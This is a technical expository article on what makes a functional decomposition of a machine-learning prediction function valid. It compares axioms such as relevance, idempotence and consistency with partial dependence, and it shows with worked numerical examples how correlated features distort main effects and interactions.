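# What makes a functional decomposition of a learned model valid, and which feature-effect methods qualify

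## How a prediction function is split into effects, and why the split is not unique

A functional decomposition writes the output of a trained machine-learning model as the sum of a constant, a function of each input, a function of each pair of inputs, and so on up to a function of all the inputs together. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the version for statistically independent inputs to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. People now apply it to models that people can't interpret directly, hoping to get curves and surfaces that a doctor or an actuary can examine. *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (2025) names medicine, ecology and insurance as fields where the opacity of models has made them hard to use.

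Training a model on a data set produces a prediction function f, which takes the values of d features (such as floor area, year of construction and distance to the station) and returns one number, such as a predicted price. The f of a linear regression fits on one line. A neural network or an ensemble of five hundred decision trees also has an f that a computer can evaluate quickly, but its formula is far too long to learn anything from. Ferrere and colleagues use "black box" for a model whose output anyone can request at any input but whose internal structure is inaccessible. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) presents a software package that builds a readable sum from the prediction function of such a model.

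With two features the sum has four parts:

f(x1, x2) = f∅ + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

Each part is a component. The constant is f∅, the main effects are f1 and f2, and the interaction f12 holds whatever the two features do jointly once the lower parts are out of the way. For d features the general form is

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), summed over every subset S of the d features,

where x_S means the values of the features in S. Any feature is either in S or out of it, so there are 2^d subsets and 2^d components. Three features give eight. Ten give 1,024: one constant, 10 main effects, 45 pairs, 120 triples and 848 components of four features or more. At twenty features the count passes a million.

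A million component functions are too many to plot, so the decomposition is useful only if most of them are zero or negligible. For some models that is true by construction. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, point out that a boosted tree ensemble is a sum of trees, each of which may use only a few features. If one tree splits on features 1 and 2 and another on features 3, 4 and 5, their sum contains no five-way interaction.

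### Two conditions, and how little they fix

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, set two minimal conditions for calling something an additive decomposition at all. The first is completeness: the components add up to f at every input. The second is that each component depends on its own features only. (Their word for the second condition is "independence", which has nothing to do with the statistical independence of features discussed below.)

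The second condition makes it possible to plot a component. If f1 depends on floor area alone, it is a single curve, and two houses of the same size get the same floor-area effect whatever else differs between them. Hiabu and colleagues call an explanation with this property global. In a local explanation, the score for floor area may also depend on the house's age and all its other features.

Together, the two conditions still exclude almost no decompositions. For example, the top component, which uses all d features, can equal f while every other component is zero. Gevaert and Saeys call this the trivial decomposition. It is complete and each component depends only on its own features, but it is no easier to understand than the model itself.

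The same construction works with any choice of lower-order terms. For example, let f1(x1) = 7·x1, let f2(x2) = x2², and define the top component as f minus all the lower-order terms. The components then sum exactly to f. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, make this point when they explain why adding up to f is too weak a requirement. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) likewise notes that the last component always permits an exact decomposition. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the individual components are meaningful.

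Gevaert and Saeys give the example f = x1 + x2·x3. The formula suggests a main effect x1 and an interaction x2·x3, but the main effect can also be 2·x1 if a three-feature component, x2·x3 − x1, cancels the extra x1. At x1 = 3, x2 = 2, x3 = 4, the first split gives 3 + 8 and the second gives 6 + 5, and both sum to 11. More generally, for any number c, the main effect can be c·x1 if the higher component is x2·x3 + (1 − c)·x1. With c = 0, feature 1 has no main effect. With c = −1, its main effect slopes downwards, and the sum at the same input is −3 + 14, again 11. Depending on the split, someone shown only the main-effect plots would conclude that feature 1 raises the prediction, lowers it or has no effect on it.

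One way to narrow the choice is to forbid terms that f does not need. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every f has a unique smallest collection of feature sets from which it can be built. For this function the collection is {1} and {2, 3}, which rules out the three-feature term. When f has no interactions, forbidding unneeded terms makes the main effects unique up to constants. To see why, suppose g1(x1) + g2(x2) and h1(x1) + h2(x2) are the same function. Then g1 − h1 equals h2 − g2. Since one side involves only x1 and the other only x2, and the two can vary freely, both sides must be constant.

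When features interact, the ban does not make the split unique. The product x2·x3 also equals 5·x2 + x2·(x3 − 5), and both versions use only features 2 and 3. The smallest collection determines which features have to appear together, but not how much of the product belongs to the pair and how much to x2 alone.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, work this out for the model that statisticians most often use for interactions, a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2, where a, b, c and d are now fixed numbers. For any α and β it equals

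(a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)·x1 + (c + dα)·x2 + d·(x1 − α)(x2 − β).

With a = 0 and b = c = d = 1, choosing α = β = −1 makes both main effects vanish without changing any prediction. A second example uses features that take only the values 0 and 1. Removing suitable main effects from logical AND and logical OR leaves a multiple of "exactly one of the two is on" in each case, with a weight of 0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND, even though the two look like different sorts of interaction.

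*Neural Decomposition* (2020) acknowledges that the lack of a unique split does not matter for prediction, and adds that in an unconstrained sum the higher-order terms can absorb variation that main effects could have explained. This becomes a problem when someone interprets the individual terms. Lengerich and colleagues cite an additive model of medical records that linked asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Anyone who finds such an effect needs to know whether it is in the model or comes from an arbitrary split. When Lengerich and colleagues compared effects on real data sets before and after imposing a rule on the split, they found outright contradictions.

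### Averages when features are correlated

Most rules for choosing a split average f over some of its features, and there is more than one way to take this average. Two features are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't change the distribution of the other. They are correlated if they tend to rise and fall together, or if one tends to rise as the other falls.

In an example data set of ten houses, four are small with one bathroom, four are large with two, one is small with two, and one is large with one. Half of the houses have a second bathroom, but the share is four in five among large houses and one in five among small ones. The correlation between size and number of bathrooms is 0.6. A hypothetical model predicts a price, in thousands, of 200, plus 100 if the house is large, plus 50 if it has a second bathroom.

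The joint average takes the houses as they are, and comes to 275.

The marginal average at "large" is the model's average prediction when all ten houses are set to large and their bathrooms are left unchanged. It is 325, compared with 225 at "small". The difference of 100 is exactly what the model adds for size. In symbols, the marginal average is E[f(x1, X2)], where x1 is fixed and X2 is drawn from its own distribution regardless of x1.

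The conditional average, E[f(X1, X2) | X1 = x1], is 340 at "large", where it uses only the five houses that really are large, and 210 at "small". The difference is now 130. The extra 30 arises because large houses more often have a second bathroom, and the average includes that effect too. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, compares this kind of excess to omitted-variable bias, the error caused by leaving a relevant variable out of a regression.

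The marginal average also has a weakness. Apley draws 200 points along the line x2 = x1, with a little random noise (standard deviation 0.05) added to each coordinate. Computing the marginal average at x1 = 0.3 requires evaluating f over the whole range of x2, although every data point near x1 = 0.3 also has x2 near 0.3. Most of the average therefore comes from regions without training data, where a flexible model can return almost anything. If the features are independent, the two averages are equal.

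Averaging over several features at once requires another choice. Gevaert and Saeys distinguish between drawing the features' values together, from a single row of the data, and drawing each value separately. In the example, 40% of houses are large with two bathrooms. Drawing size and number of bathrooms separately reduces that share to 25%.

Correlation also applies to functions of the features, and therefore to components. Suppose each house gets a size score of +0.5 if it is large and −0.5 if it is small, and a bathroom score defined the same way. The product of the two scores is +0.25 for the eight houses where they agree and −0.25 for the other two, so it averages 0.15. Iwasawa and Matsumori treat this average product, E[g(X)·h(X)] for two functions g and h, as an inner product, like the dot product of two arrows. A function's length is the square root of its inner product with itself,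 which is 0.5 for both scores. Dividing 0.15 by the product of the two lengths gives 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the functions. This is also their ordinary correlation, because both scores average zero. Functions whose inner product is zero are orthogonal. The angle depends on the data as well as the functions, so the same two scores would have been orthogonal if size and bathrooms had been independent.

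These tools show why one popular repair falls short. Suppose every component except the constant must average zero. Lengerich and colleagues show that this leaves one of the two numbers α and β free. If the features have mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.5, their formula allows both of these splits of x1 + x2 + x1·x2:

0.5 + 0.5·x1 + 2·x2 + (x1 − 1)(x2 + 0.5)

0.5 + 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 + (x1 + 0.5)(x2 − 1)

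Every component except the constant averages zero in both decompositions, but the main effect of x1 is four times as steep in the second as in the first.

### The running example

From here on, we test each way of choosing components on f = x1·x2, the simplest function with an interaction. Both features, X1 and X2, follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is ρ, usually 0.5.

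Some properties of f do not depend on how it is split. The average prediction is ρ and the variance of the predictions is 1 + ρ², which give 0.5 and 1.25 in the usual case of ρ = 0.5. Raising x1 by one unit changes f by x2, so f rises by 2 when x2 = 2 and falls by 2 when x2 = −2. At ρ = 0.5, the features share a sign in two inputs out of three, compared with one in two if they were independent. The average of X1 is ρ·x2 = 1 among inputs with x2 = 2, while its marginal average is 0. The formula for f has no separate term for x1 or x2, and the methods disagree on whether either feature should still get a main effect and what shape that effect should have.

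These methods give different decompositions because they start from different principles. Ferrere and colleagues follow the orthogonality tradition, which requires each component to be orthogonal to every function that uses only some of its features. Hiabu and colleagues average over features and build the components from the resulting averages. Apley adds up small local changes in f between realistic inputs. Decomposing the resulting components a second time leaves them unchanged, a kind of self-consistency that Iwasawa and Matsumori make a formal requirement. Asashiba and colleagues choose the low-order sum with the smallest squared error against f.

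## The properties proposed as requirements

Completeness and the requirement that each component depend only on its own features apply to a single decomposition of a single function. To rule out more decompositions, we have to assess the method, which is the rule that takes any prediction function and returns its components. A method can go wrong by treating related functions inconsistently, for example by splitting a model one way and part of that model another way.

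Iwasawa and Matsumori describe a method as a family of operators H_J, one for each set J of features. H_J takes a function f and returns another function, the component for J, written f_J = H_J(f). The operators must be linear, so the components of f + g are those of f plus those of g, and doubling f doubles every component. (The proofs also assume that the features and functions are bounded. Those in the running example are not, but every average it needs exists and the algebra is the same.) Iwasawa and Matsumori set six requirements, P1 to P6, and call a method that meets all of them an interaction decomposition, or ID.

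### The six requirements and what each one excludes

P1, unbiasedness, fixes the constant at the average prediction, H_∅(f) = E[f(X)], and requires every other component to average zero. In the ten-house price model, the constant is then 275, size contributes +50 or −50, and bathrooms contribute +25 or −25. Without P1, the constant could be 0 and the size effect 200 for a small house and 300 for a large one, so a small size would appear to raise the price. Iwasawa and Matsumori concede that P1 is arguably unnecessary. But any method that meets the other five properties can also meet P1 after a shift of constants, so requiring it has no drawback and removes a source of arbitrariness.

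P2, relevance, depends on a definition. Say that a function g has no joint part in J if g is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature of J. For two features, the test is a double difference:

g(x1, x2) − g(a1, x2) − g(x1, a2) + g(a1, a2) = 0 for all values of x1, x2, a1 and a2.

The house model gives 350 − 300 − 250 + 200 = 0, so its two features have no joint part. Iwasawa and Matsumori write this condition as a vanishing mixed derivative, ∂g/∂x_J = 0, but define the condition through differences so that it also covers functions with jumps, such as tree ensembles. P2 requires that if ∂g/∂x_J = 0, then H_J(g) = 0.

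A decomposition can easily break P2 by accident. Suppose a model adds 100 for a large house and ignores bathrooms. Its average prediction is 80 among houses with two bathrooms and 20 among those with one, because large houses usually have two. A rule that uses these conditional averages to build main effects gives bathrooms an effect of +30 for two and −30 for one, then cancels it with an interaction of −30 or +30 between bathrooms and size. The components add up exactly to the model's prediction and each averages zero, but two of them describe a feature the model does not use.

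P3, lean decomposability, requires that a function of the features in J be rebuilt from the components for J and its subsets alone:

Σ H_K(g) = g, summed over every K ⊆ J, whenever g depends only on x_J.

Taking J to be all the features gives completeness. P3 excludes the method that returns the average prediction as the constant and zero for every other component, even though that method satisfies P1, P2, P4 and P5. It also excludes a centred form of the trivial decomposition, where the top component is f − E[f(X)] and all components between the constant and the top are zero. This form gives no size effect for a model that uses only size, when there should be one.

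P4 and P5 apply when a method decomposes one of its own components, f_J. P4, idempotence, requires the J component of f_J to be f_J itself, so H_J(f_J) = f_J. P5, operational orthogonality, requires every other component of f_J to be zero, so H_K(f_J) = 0 for K ≠ J. Iwasawa and Matsumori argue that the terms of a decomposition should be indivisible. They want to rule out interactions that still contain a main effect. One widely used recipe, worked through below, can return −x3 as the interaction of features 1 and 3, but when it decomposes −x3, it assigns all of it to the main effect of feature 3.

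P6, consistency with partial dependence (PD), is the only one of the six properties that refers to a particular method. PD fixes the features in J at x_J and averages f over the marginal joint distribution of the other features: PD_J(x_J) = E[f(x_J, X_rest)]. When all the features are independent, P6 requires the components for J and its subsets to add up to PD_J.

The methods that P6 excludes include anchoring, which evaluates f with the unwanted features set to one fixed value. If the fixed value is 5 and the two features are independent, anchoring splits x1·x2 into main effects 5·x1 and 5·x2 and the interaction x1·x2 − 5·x1 − 5·x2. All of that passes P1 to P5. Under P6 both main effects must vanish, since the average of X2 is zero. (Iwasawa and Matsumori's own illustration anchors at zero and centres the result without subtracting the lower-order terms. In that form it already fails P2,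 because it hands the pair the whole of x1 + x2. The version with the subtraction, which they build later in the same paper, is the one that only P6 stops.)

For a polynomial, reading the components off the written formula also satisfies P1 to P5. The main effect of x1 is then the sum of all terms that contain x1 and no other feature. But the formula depends on how the data were recorded. If a file stores z = x2 + 5 instead of x2, then x1·x2 becomes x1·z − 5·x1, and feature 1 gains a main effect of −5·x1 although no prediction has changed. Even so, Iwasawa and Matsumori regard P6 as debatable and treat it somewhat apart from the other five.

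### How the requirements depend on each other

The six overlap a good deal. P4 follows from P3 and P5. Since f_J depends only on the features in J, P3 makes its components for J and the subsets of J add up to f_J, and P5 sets all of these to zero except the one for J:

f_J = Σ H_K(f_J), over K ⊆ J, = H_J(f_J).

P5 also makes half of P1 redundant, because H_∅ is the average, so H_∅(f_J) = 0 already means that f_J averages zero. Given P2, P5 only needs checking for sets K strictly inside J, since P2 already makes H_K(f_J) zero when K contains a feature outside J. P2 and completeness together imply P3. If g uses only the features in J, P2 sets every component with an outside feature to zero, so the remaining components sum to g and involve only features in J.

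Additive recovery needs only linearity and P1 to P3. Suppose f = g1(x1) + g2(x2). By linearity, H_1(f) = H_1(g1) + H_1(g2). P2 makes H_1(g2) zero, because g2 does not involve x1. P3 gives g1 = H_∅(g1) + H_1(g1), and P1 identifies H_∅(g1) as the average of g1. So

H_1(f) = g1(x1) − E[g1(X1)],

and P2 makes the interaction zero. Correlation plays no part in the derivation. A method with these properties returns ±50 for size in the house model whether or not large houses tend to have more bathrooms.

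Together, P2 and P4 also imply that a nonzero interaction component can't be a lower-order function, which matters for reading plots. If f_J had no joint part in J, then H_J(f_J) would be zero by P2. Since H_J(f_J) equals f_J by P4, f_J would also be zero.

Apley's work on accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up small local changes in f, had already described several of these properties: zero-mean components, additive recovery, and what it called an orthogonality-like property, which corresponds to P4 and P5. Iwasawa and Matsumori object that the presentation made these look like special strengths of ALE, when in their view any method said to isolate interactions should have them.

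With only two features, P4 and P5 follow from P1 to P3. The interaction is f − E[f(X)] − H_1(f) − H_2(f). Applying H_1 to it gives H_1(f) − H_1(f) = 0, because H_1 leaves H_1(f) unchanged and maps both the constant and H_2(f) to zero. A method that satisfies P1 to P3 can therefore fail the second pass only on a function of three or more features.

### A recipe for methods that meet them

Testing every new method against the whole list is laborious. Iwasawa and Matsumori prove a theorem that replaces the test with a construction. It starts from rough operators L_J, one for each nonempty set J, which turn f into a function of the features in J. L_J(f) may still contain lower-order effects. It has to meet two conditions:

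- P2*: if g has no joint part in J, then L_J(g) has none either.
- P3*: if g depends only on the features in J, then L_J(g) − g has no joint part in J.

The final operators come from a recursion that runs from small sets to large ones. The constant is H_∅ = E, and then

H_J(f) = L_J(f) − Σ H_K(L_J(f)), summed over every K strictly inside J.

The operator H_J applies L_J and subtracts the lower-order components of the result. By the theorem, the operators H_J always satisfy P1 to P5. They also satisfy P6 if, whenever the features are independent, L_J(f) and PD_J differ only by terms with no joint part in J (condition P6*).

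The proof is by induction. Suppose g has no joint part in J. Then, by P2*, neither does L_J(g), so L_J(g) is a sum of functions of smaller sets. By the induction hypothesis, the operators for smaller sets satisfy P2 and P3, so they rebuild that sum exactly. Subtracting their output therefore leaves zero, which proves P2 for J. For P3, take a g that depends only on the features in J and write L_J(g) = g + h, where h has no joint part. The subtraction removes h, by the same argument, and turns g into g minus its own lower-order components. Adding those components back gives g. P5 holds because the subtraction has removed everything that a smaller operator could extract.

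The conditions are also necessary. Any method that satisfies P1 to P5 can be built with the recipe by taking its own H_J as the L_J, so the theorem describes all such methods.

For two features the recursion has two kinds of step after the constant:

H_1(f) = L_1(f) − E[L_1(f)], and likewise for feature 2

H_12(f) = L_12(f) − E[L_12(f)] − H_1(L_12(f)) − H_2(L_12(f))

If f = x1·x2, the two features have correlation 0.5, and L_J is the marginal average, then L_1(f) = x1·E[X2] = 0, so neither feature has a main effect. L_12 has no features left to average over, so it returns f. The interaction is x1·x2 − 0.5.

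Iwasawa and Matsumori use the same recipe to devise a new method. It compares each value of a feature with a representative value such as the mean, and averages the difference among inputs that actually have the value in question. In the running example the mean is 0, so

L_1(f) = E[f(x1, X2) − f(0, X2) | X1 = x1] = x1·(0.5·x1) = 0.5·x1².

After centring, the main effect of x1 is 0.5·(x1² − 1), a U-shaped curve, and the same holds for feature 2. The double difference, used as L_12, is x1·x2, and the recursion then gives the interaction x1·x2 − 0.5·x1² − 0.5·x2² + 0.5. Both methods meet all six requirements but disagree on whether x1 has a main effect, so P1 to P6 rule out some methods without determining a unique decomposition.

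### Why the lower-order terms must come from L_J(f)

The recursion has an obvious shortcut. Having computed the lower-order components of f at earlier steps, one could subtract those and skip decomposing L_J(f). The shortcut is

f_J = L_J(f) − Σ f_K, summed over every K strictly inside J,

and it is the formula in much of the literature. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026), for instance, defines the effect of a feature set in this way, with marginal averages as the starting point. With correlated features the shortcut breaks P4 and P5.

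Iwasawa and Matsumori give the example f = x1·x2·x3. Let U, V and W be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and set X1 = U, X2 = U + V and X3 = W, so that features 1 and 2 are correlated and feature 3 is independent of both. The main effect of feature 3 is the marginal average at x3, which is x3·E[X1·X2] = x3, since E[U·(U + V)] = 1. The average for the pair {1, 3} holds x1 and x3 fixed and averages over X2, which gives x1·x3·E[X2] = 0.

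The shortcut now subtracts the main effect x3 from a function that is zero everywhere, so the "interaction" of features 1 and 3 becomes −x3, as does that of features 2 and 3. For the components to sum correctly, the three-feature component has to be x1·x2·x3 + x3. At x3 = 2, a plot of the pair {1, 3} would show −2 at every value of x1.

The error arose because L_13(f) never contained x3. The main effect x3 comes from averaging over X1 and X2 together, where their correlation matters, so it does not appear when we average over X2 with x1 held fixed. The recursion in the theorem avoids the error by decomposing L_13(f) itself. Since L_13(f) is zero, its lower-order components are zero, and so is the interaction. The full decomposition has a main effect x3, no two-feature interactions, and a three-feature component x1·x2·x3 − x3.

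If all features are independent, the two recipes agree, because averaging over some features and then over others gives the same result as averaging over all of them at once. The shortcut probably spread because it is correct in that setting, where the formula originated.

### Splits as rules for removing features

Gevaert and Saeys reach a similar list of properties but start from a removal operator R_T, which turns f into a function that no longer depends on the features in T. R_∅ leaves f unchanged. Two ways to remove the features in T are to average over them and to fix them at constant values.

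A removal operator for every set of features determines a split, which Gevaert and Saeys call the canonical additive decomposition. For two features it is

f∅ = R_12(f)

f1 = R_2(f) − R_12(f)

f2 = R_1(f) − R_12(f)

f12 = f − R_1(f) − R_2(f) + R_12(f)

The main effect of feature 1 is what remains after removing feature 2, minus what remains after removing both. The general formula continues the alternating signs:

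f_J = Σ (−1)^(|J| − |K|) · R_(all but K)(f), summed over every K ⊆ J,

where |J| is the number of features in J. When the components are added up, everything cancels except R_∅(f), which is f.

Gevaert and Saeys also prove the converse, that every additive decomposition is a canonical one for some set of removal operators. Given any decomposition, let R_T(f) be the sum of all components that use no feature from T. This function doesn't depend on the features in T, and putting it into the formula returns the original components. The trivial decomposition, for example, corresponds to the rule that removing any feature leaves zero. So the theorem by itself doesn't exclude any decomposition, and deciding which components to accept becomes a matter of deciding which way of removing features to accept.

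Under the joint marginal average, removing either feature from x1·x2 in the running example leaves 0, and removing both leaves the average prediction, 0.5. The canonical formula then gives a constant of 0.5, two "main effects" that are each −0.5 at every value, and an interaction of x1·x2 + 0.5. This decomposition violates P1, and also P5, because a second pass moves each −0.5 into the constant. Centring fixes the decomposition, as it always does with two features, but no centring fixes the −x3 in the three-feature example.

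### Minimality and separability

Gevaert and Saeys then list properties that a decomposition may have. They define linearity as Iwasawa and Matsumori do. Minimality forbids unnecessary terms. A component may be nonzero only if its feature set is contained in one of the sets in the smallest collection needed to represent f.

Three further properties require the decomposition to preserve some structure of f. Independence preservation requires that a feature f does not depend on appear in no component. Additivity preservation requires that a feature that enters f only through its own additive term appear in no interaction component. Symmetry preservation requires that two features that are interchangeable in f have matching components. The last property, idempotence, requires that applying the decomposition again to the components leave each one unchanged.

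A linear decomposition is minimal if and only if it preserves independence. Minimality implies independence preservation because an ignored feature belongs to no set in the smallest collection. For the converse, suppose f is a sum of functions that each leave out some feature of J. Independence preservation makes the J component of each summand zero, so by linearity the J component of f is also zero. The equivalence makes minimality much easier to check, because it is enough to apply the method to functions that ignore a feature and see whether any component involving that feature is nonzero. The conditional-average rule fails this test on the earlier model that ignores bathrooms.

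Their second equivalence is that a linear decomposition is idempotent if and only if its removal operators are separable:

R_S(R_T(f)) = R_(S ∪ T)(f) for all sets S and T.

If feature removal is separable, removing features one at a time, in any order, gives the same function as removing them together, and removing a feature twice has the same effect as removing it once. Joint marginal averages of correlated features are not separable. For example, if x2 has mean 0 and covariance 0.5 with x1, removing feature 2 and then feature 1 from x1·x2 leaves 0, but removing both at once leaves 0.5.

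In the three-feature example, the construction theorem's recipe starts from averages that are not separable and produces a split whose removal operators are separable. In the corrected split of x1·x2·x3, the components without feature 2 add up to x3. Removing feature 2 with this split's operator therefore leaves x3, whereas the plain marginal average leaves 0. Removing feature 1 next still leaves x3, and so does removing both features together.

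Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, had already worked out the separable case. They start from one removal operator R_j per feature and impose three conditions. R_j(f) must not depend on x_j, R_j must leave f alone if f already ignores x_j, and the order of removal must not matter. As *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) restates their formula, the component for J is

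f_J = [product over j in J of (I − R_j)] applied to R_(all but J)(f),

where I is the operator that changes nothing. One removes every feature outside J and then, for each feature in J, subtracts whatever survives its removal. Anchoring both features at 5 turns x1·x2 into

25 + 5·(x1 − 5) + 5·(x2 − 5) + (x1 − 5)·(x2 − 5).

Integrating each feature out over its range, independently of the others, gives the classical functional ANOVA. In both cases, the shortcut of subtracting the lower-order components of f works because removing the outside features does not change those components.

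Kuo and colleagues prove that every split of this kind is minimal, meaning that if f can be written without any term that uses all the features in some set Z, then every component whose set contains Z is zero. The proof needs their second condition, that removing a feature that f ignores leaves f unchanged. Without it, separability does not imply minimality, although Gevaert and Saeys state that it does. The trivial decomposition is linear and separable but not minimal, because removing feature 1 turns even a function that ignores feature 1 into zero. Adding the condition makes the implication hold, since R_(S ∪ {j})(f) = R_S(R_j(f)) = R_S(f) for any f that ignores feature j.

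The 2026 paper on survival models cites Kuo and colleagues, among others, for the claim that the split by marginal averages is minimal. With correlated features, those averages are not built from single-feature operators, so the 2010 theorem does not cover them. The claim is still true, since Iwasawa and Matsumori prove P2 directly for a centred version of that split, and centring affects only constants. But minimality did not prevent the −x3 term. The smallest collection for x1·x2·x3 is the single set {1, 2, 3}, so minimality allows a component for every subset and does not limit what the components contain.

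### The two lists compared

| Iwasawa and Matsumori | Gevaert and Saeys | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear operators | Linearity | Same |
| P1, unbiasedness | None | Fixes constants only |
| P2, relevance | Minimality | Same; equals independence preservation for linear methods |
| P3, lean decomposability | Completeness with minimality | The pair implies P3 |
| P4 and P5 together | Idempotence | Same; equals separability for linear methods |
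| P6, consistency with PD | None | Involves a distribution |
| Additive recovery (derived) | Additivity preservation | Recovery also fixes the main effects |
| None | Symmetry preservation | Not implied by P1 to P6 |

Gevaert and Saeys use "idempotence" to mean P4 and P5 combined, while Iwasawa and Matsumori use it to mean P4 alone.

P1 to P6 do not include symmetry. The construction theorem lets each set of features have its own kind of L_J, and Iwasawa and Matsumori propose hybrids that use one kind for main effects and another for interactions. If L_1 is the marginal average and L_2 is the comparison with a representative value, then in the running example feature 1 gets no main effect, feature 2 gets 0.5·(x2² − 1), and the interaction is x1·x2 − 0.5·x2². This decomposition meets all six requirements, even though x1·x2 and the joint distribution are both symmetric in the two features.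 Nobody would propose such a method on purpose, but only symmetry preservation rules it out.

### Three meanings of orthogonality

Operational orthogonality (P5) describes what happens when a method is applied again to its own output. It involves no inner product or angle. Two other properties are also called orthogonality, and they concern correlations between components under the data distribution.

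Mutual orthogonality means that any two different components are uncorrelated. Hierarchical orthogonality requires each component f_J to be uncorrelated with every function that uses only a strict subset of the features in J. *SAILS* (2026), which describes a surrogate method for analysing interactions, writes this as a vanishing condition, weighted by the joint density if features are correlated. For two features, the average of f12 over inputs with the same x2 must be zero for every value of x2, and the same must hold with the features swapped.

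The main effects in the house model, ±50 and ±25, are not mutually orthogonal because their correlation is 0.6, but they can satisfy the other two properties. They satisfy hierarchical orthogonality because neither {size} nor {bathrooms} contains the other, so each main effect only has to be uncorrelated with constants. A method with additive recovery also returns each main effect unchanged on a second pass. Making the components mutually orthogonal requires changing the main effects and introducing an artificial interaction to make up the difference, because the main effects of an additive function are unique up to constants.

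In the running example, the split into 0.5, two zero main effects and x1·x2 − 0.5 is operationally orthogonal. It is also mutually orthogonal, but trivially, because zero is uncorrelated with everything. It fails hierarchical orthogonality because the interaction's average at a given x1 is 0.5·(x1² − 1), which is zero only at x1 = 1 and x1 = −1. The correlation between this interaction and x1² is about 0.63. A component can therefore be stable under its own method and still share considerable variation with a function of one feature.

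### What would make an interaction "pure"

Recent papers often call an interaction component pure, but Gevaert and Saeys note that the term still lacks a full definition. It usually refers to how the component is computed. *GRANITE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanations within regions of the data, uses "pure" for what remains after subtracting lower-order effects. It does this for independent features, where the procedure is sound. The survival-model paper applies the word to its marginal decomposition whether or not the features are independent. In Iwasawa and Matsumori's example, its formula gives −x3 as the pure effect of features 1 and 3, although −x3 depends only on feature 3.

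P2 and P4 together exclude that case, so "pure" could be defined as self-consistent. It could also be defined as uncorrelated with every lower-order function, which fits *SAILS*, where the vanishing conditions define a pure two-way effect. The two definitions disagree even for a function as simple as x1·x2 when x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5. Methods that meet P1 to P6 can give the two-way effect as x1·x2 − 0.5 or as x1·x2 − 0.5·x1² − 0.5·x2² + 0.5, and each is self-consistent under its own method. Their covariances with x1² are 1 and −0.25, so neither is pure by the vanishing conditions.

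## Functional ANOVA and the case for orthogonal components

The older approach defines a pure interaction as one that is uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its features. It comes from analysis of variance (ANOVA), in which statisticians divide the variation of an outcome among its possible causes. Functional ANOVA divides a function in the same way.

The argument for orthogonality is that people want an interaction plot to show what two features do together that neither does alone. If the plotted surface is correlated with some function of floor area, part of it belongs in the floor-area curve, and anyone who reads only that curve misses it. Lengerich and colleagues therefore define a pure interaction as variance in the outcome that fewer variables cannot describe. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*,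 connects this with a "reluctance principle", which says a decomposition should include an interaction only if lower-order terms can't represent the same effect.

Orthogonality also limits the error from leaving out an interaction. If f12 is uncorrelated with every function of x1 and every function of x2, a plot of only the main effects shows the two curves whose sum has the smallest mean squared error against f. Any other pair of curves has a larger error unless it has the same sum.

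### The classical formula and the variance split

Assume first that the features are independent, and require every component except the constant to average zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. For two features, the average prediction at a given x1 is

E[f | x1] = f∅ + f1(x1) + E[f2(X2) | x1] + E[f12(x1, X2) | x1].

The last term is zero by the requirement. The third is zero because x1 carries no information about X2, and f2 averages zero. This leaves f1(x1) = E[f | x1] − E[f], and the interaction is whatever remains:

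f12 = f − E[f | x1] − E[f | x2] + E[f].

With more features, the same reasoning shows that the components for S and its subsets add up to E[f | x_S]. Solving these equations from small sets to large ones gives the classical formula,

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · E[f | x_T], summed over every T ⊆ S.

These components are mutually orthogonal. Of any two different feature sets, at least one contains a feature the other lacks, and averaging the product of the two components over that feature gives zero. The covariances between components are therefore zero, so the variance of f is the sum of the variances of its components.

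For a numerical case, let the house-price model add a further 40 when a house is large and also has a second bathroom. Its four predictions are 200 (small, one bathroom), 250 (small, two), 300 (large, one) and 390 (large, two). If size and bathrooms are independent and each splits the houses in half, the four types are equally common and the formula gives

- a constant of 285
- ±60 for size
- ±35 for bathrooms
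- an interaction of +10 for large houses with two bathrooms and small houses with one, and −10 for the rest.

The variances of the last three are 3,600, 1,225 and 100. They add up to 4,925, the variance of the four predictions, so size accounts for 73% of the variance, bathrooms for 25% and the interaction for 2%. Engineers who study which uncertain inputs most affect a simulation's output call these shares Sobol indices. In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) object that the indices assume independent inputs, which is unrealistic for many real phenomena.

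### The same formula with correlated features

The derivation used independence to drop the term E[f2(X2) | x1]. With correlated features, the formula still returns components that add up to f, but f1 now absorbs that term. The result is the conditional-expectation decomposition. Its one-feature curves, before centring, go by the name of M-plots. (The M stands for "marginal", confusingly, since the curves use the conditional average.)

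If f = x1 + x2 and both features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the average of X2 at a given x1 is ρ·x1. The main effects are therefore (1 + ρ)·x1 and (1 + ρ)·x2, and an interaction of −ρ·(x1 + x2) cancels the excess. In Iwasawa and Matsumori's version, X2 is X1 plus independent noise, and the main effect of x1 is 2·x1. A negative correlation can reverse the direction of an effect. If f = x1 + 2·x2 and ρ = −0.8, the main effect of x1 is −0.6·x1, although raising x1 with x2 fixed always raises the prediction.

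The formula also assigns effects to features that the model does not use, as it did earlier with bathrooms. In the extreme case, f = x1 and X2 is an exact copy of X1. Since X2 determines X1, the main effects are x1 and x2. The interaction is then −x2, which equals −x1 at every data point. The decomposition therefore has three components, each with the same variance as f, even though f depends only on x1.

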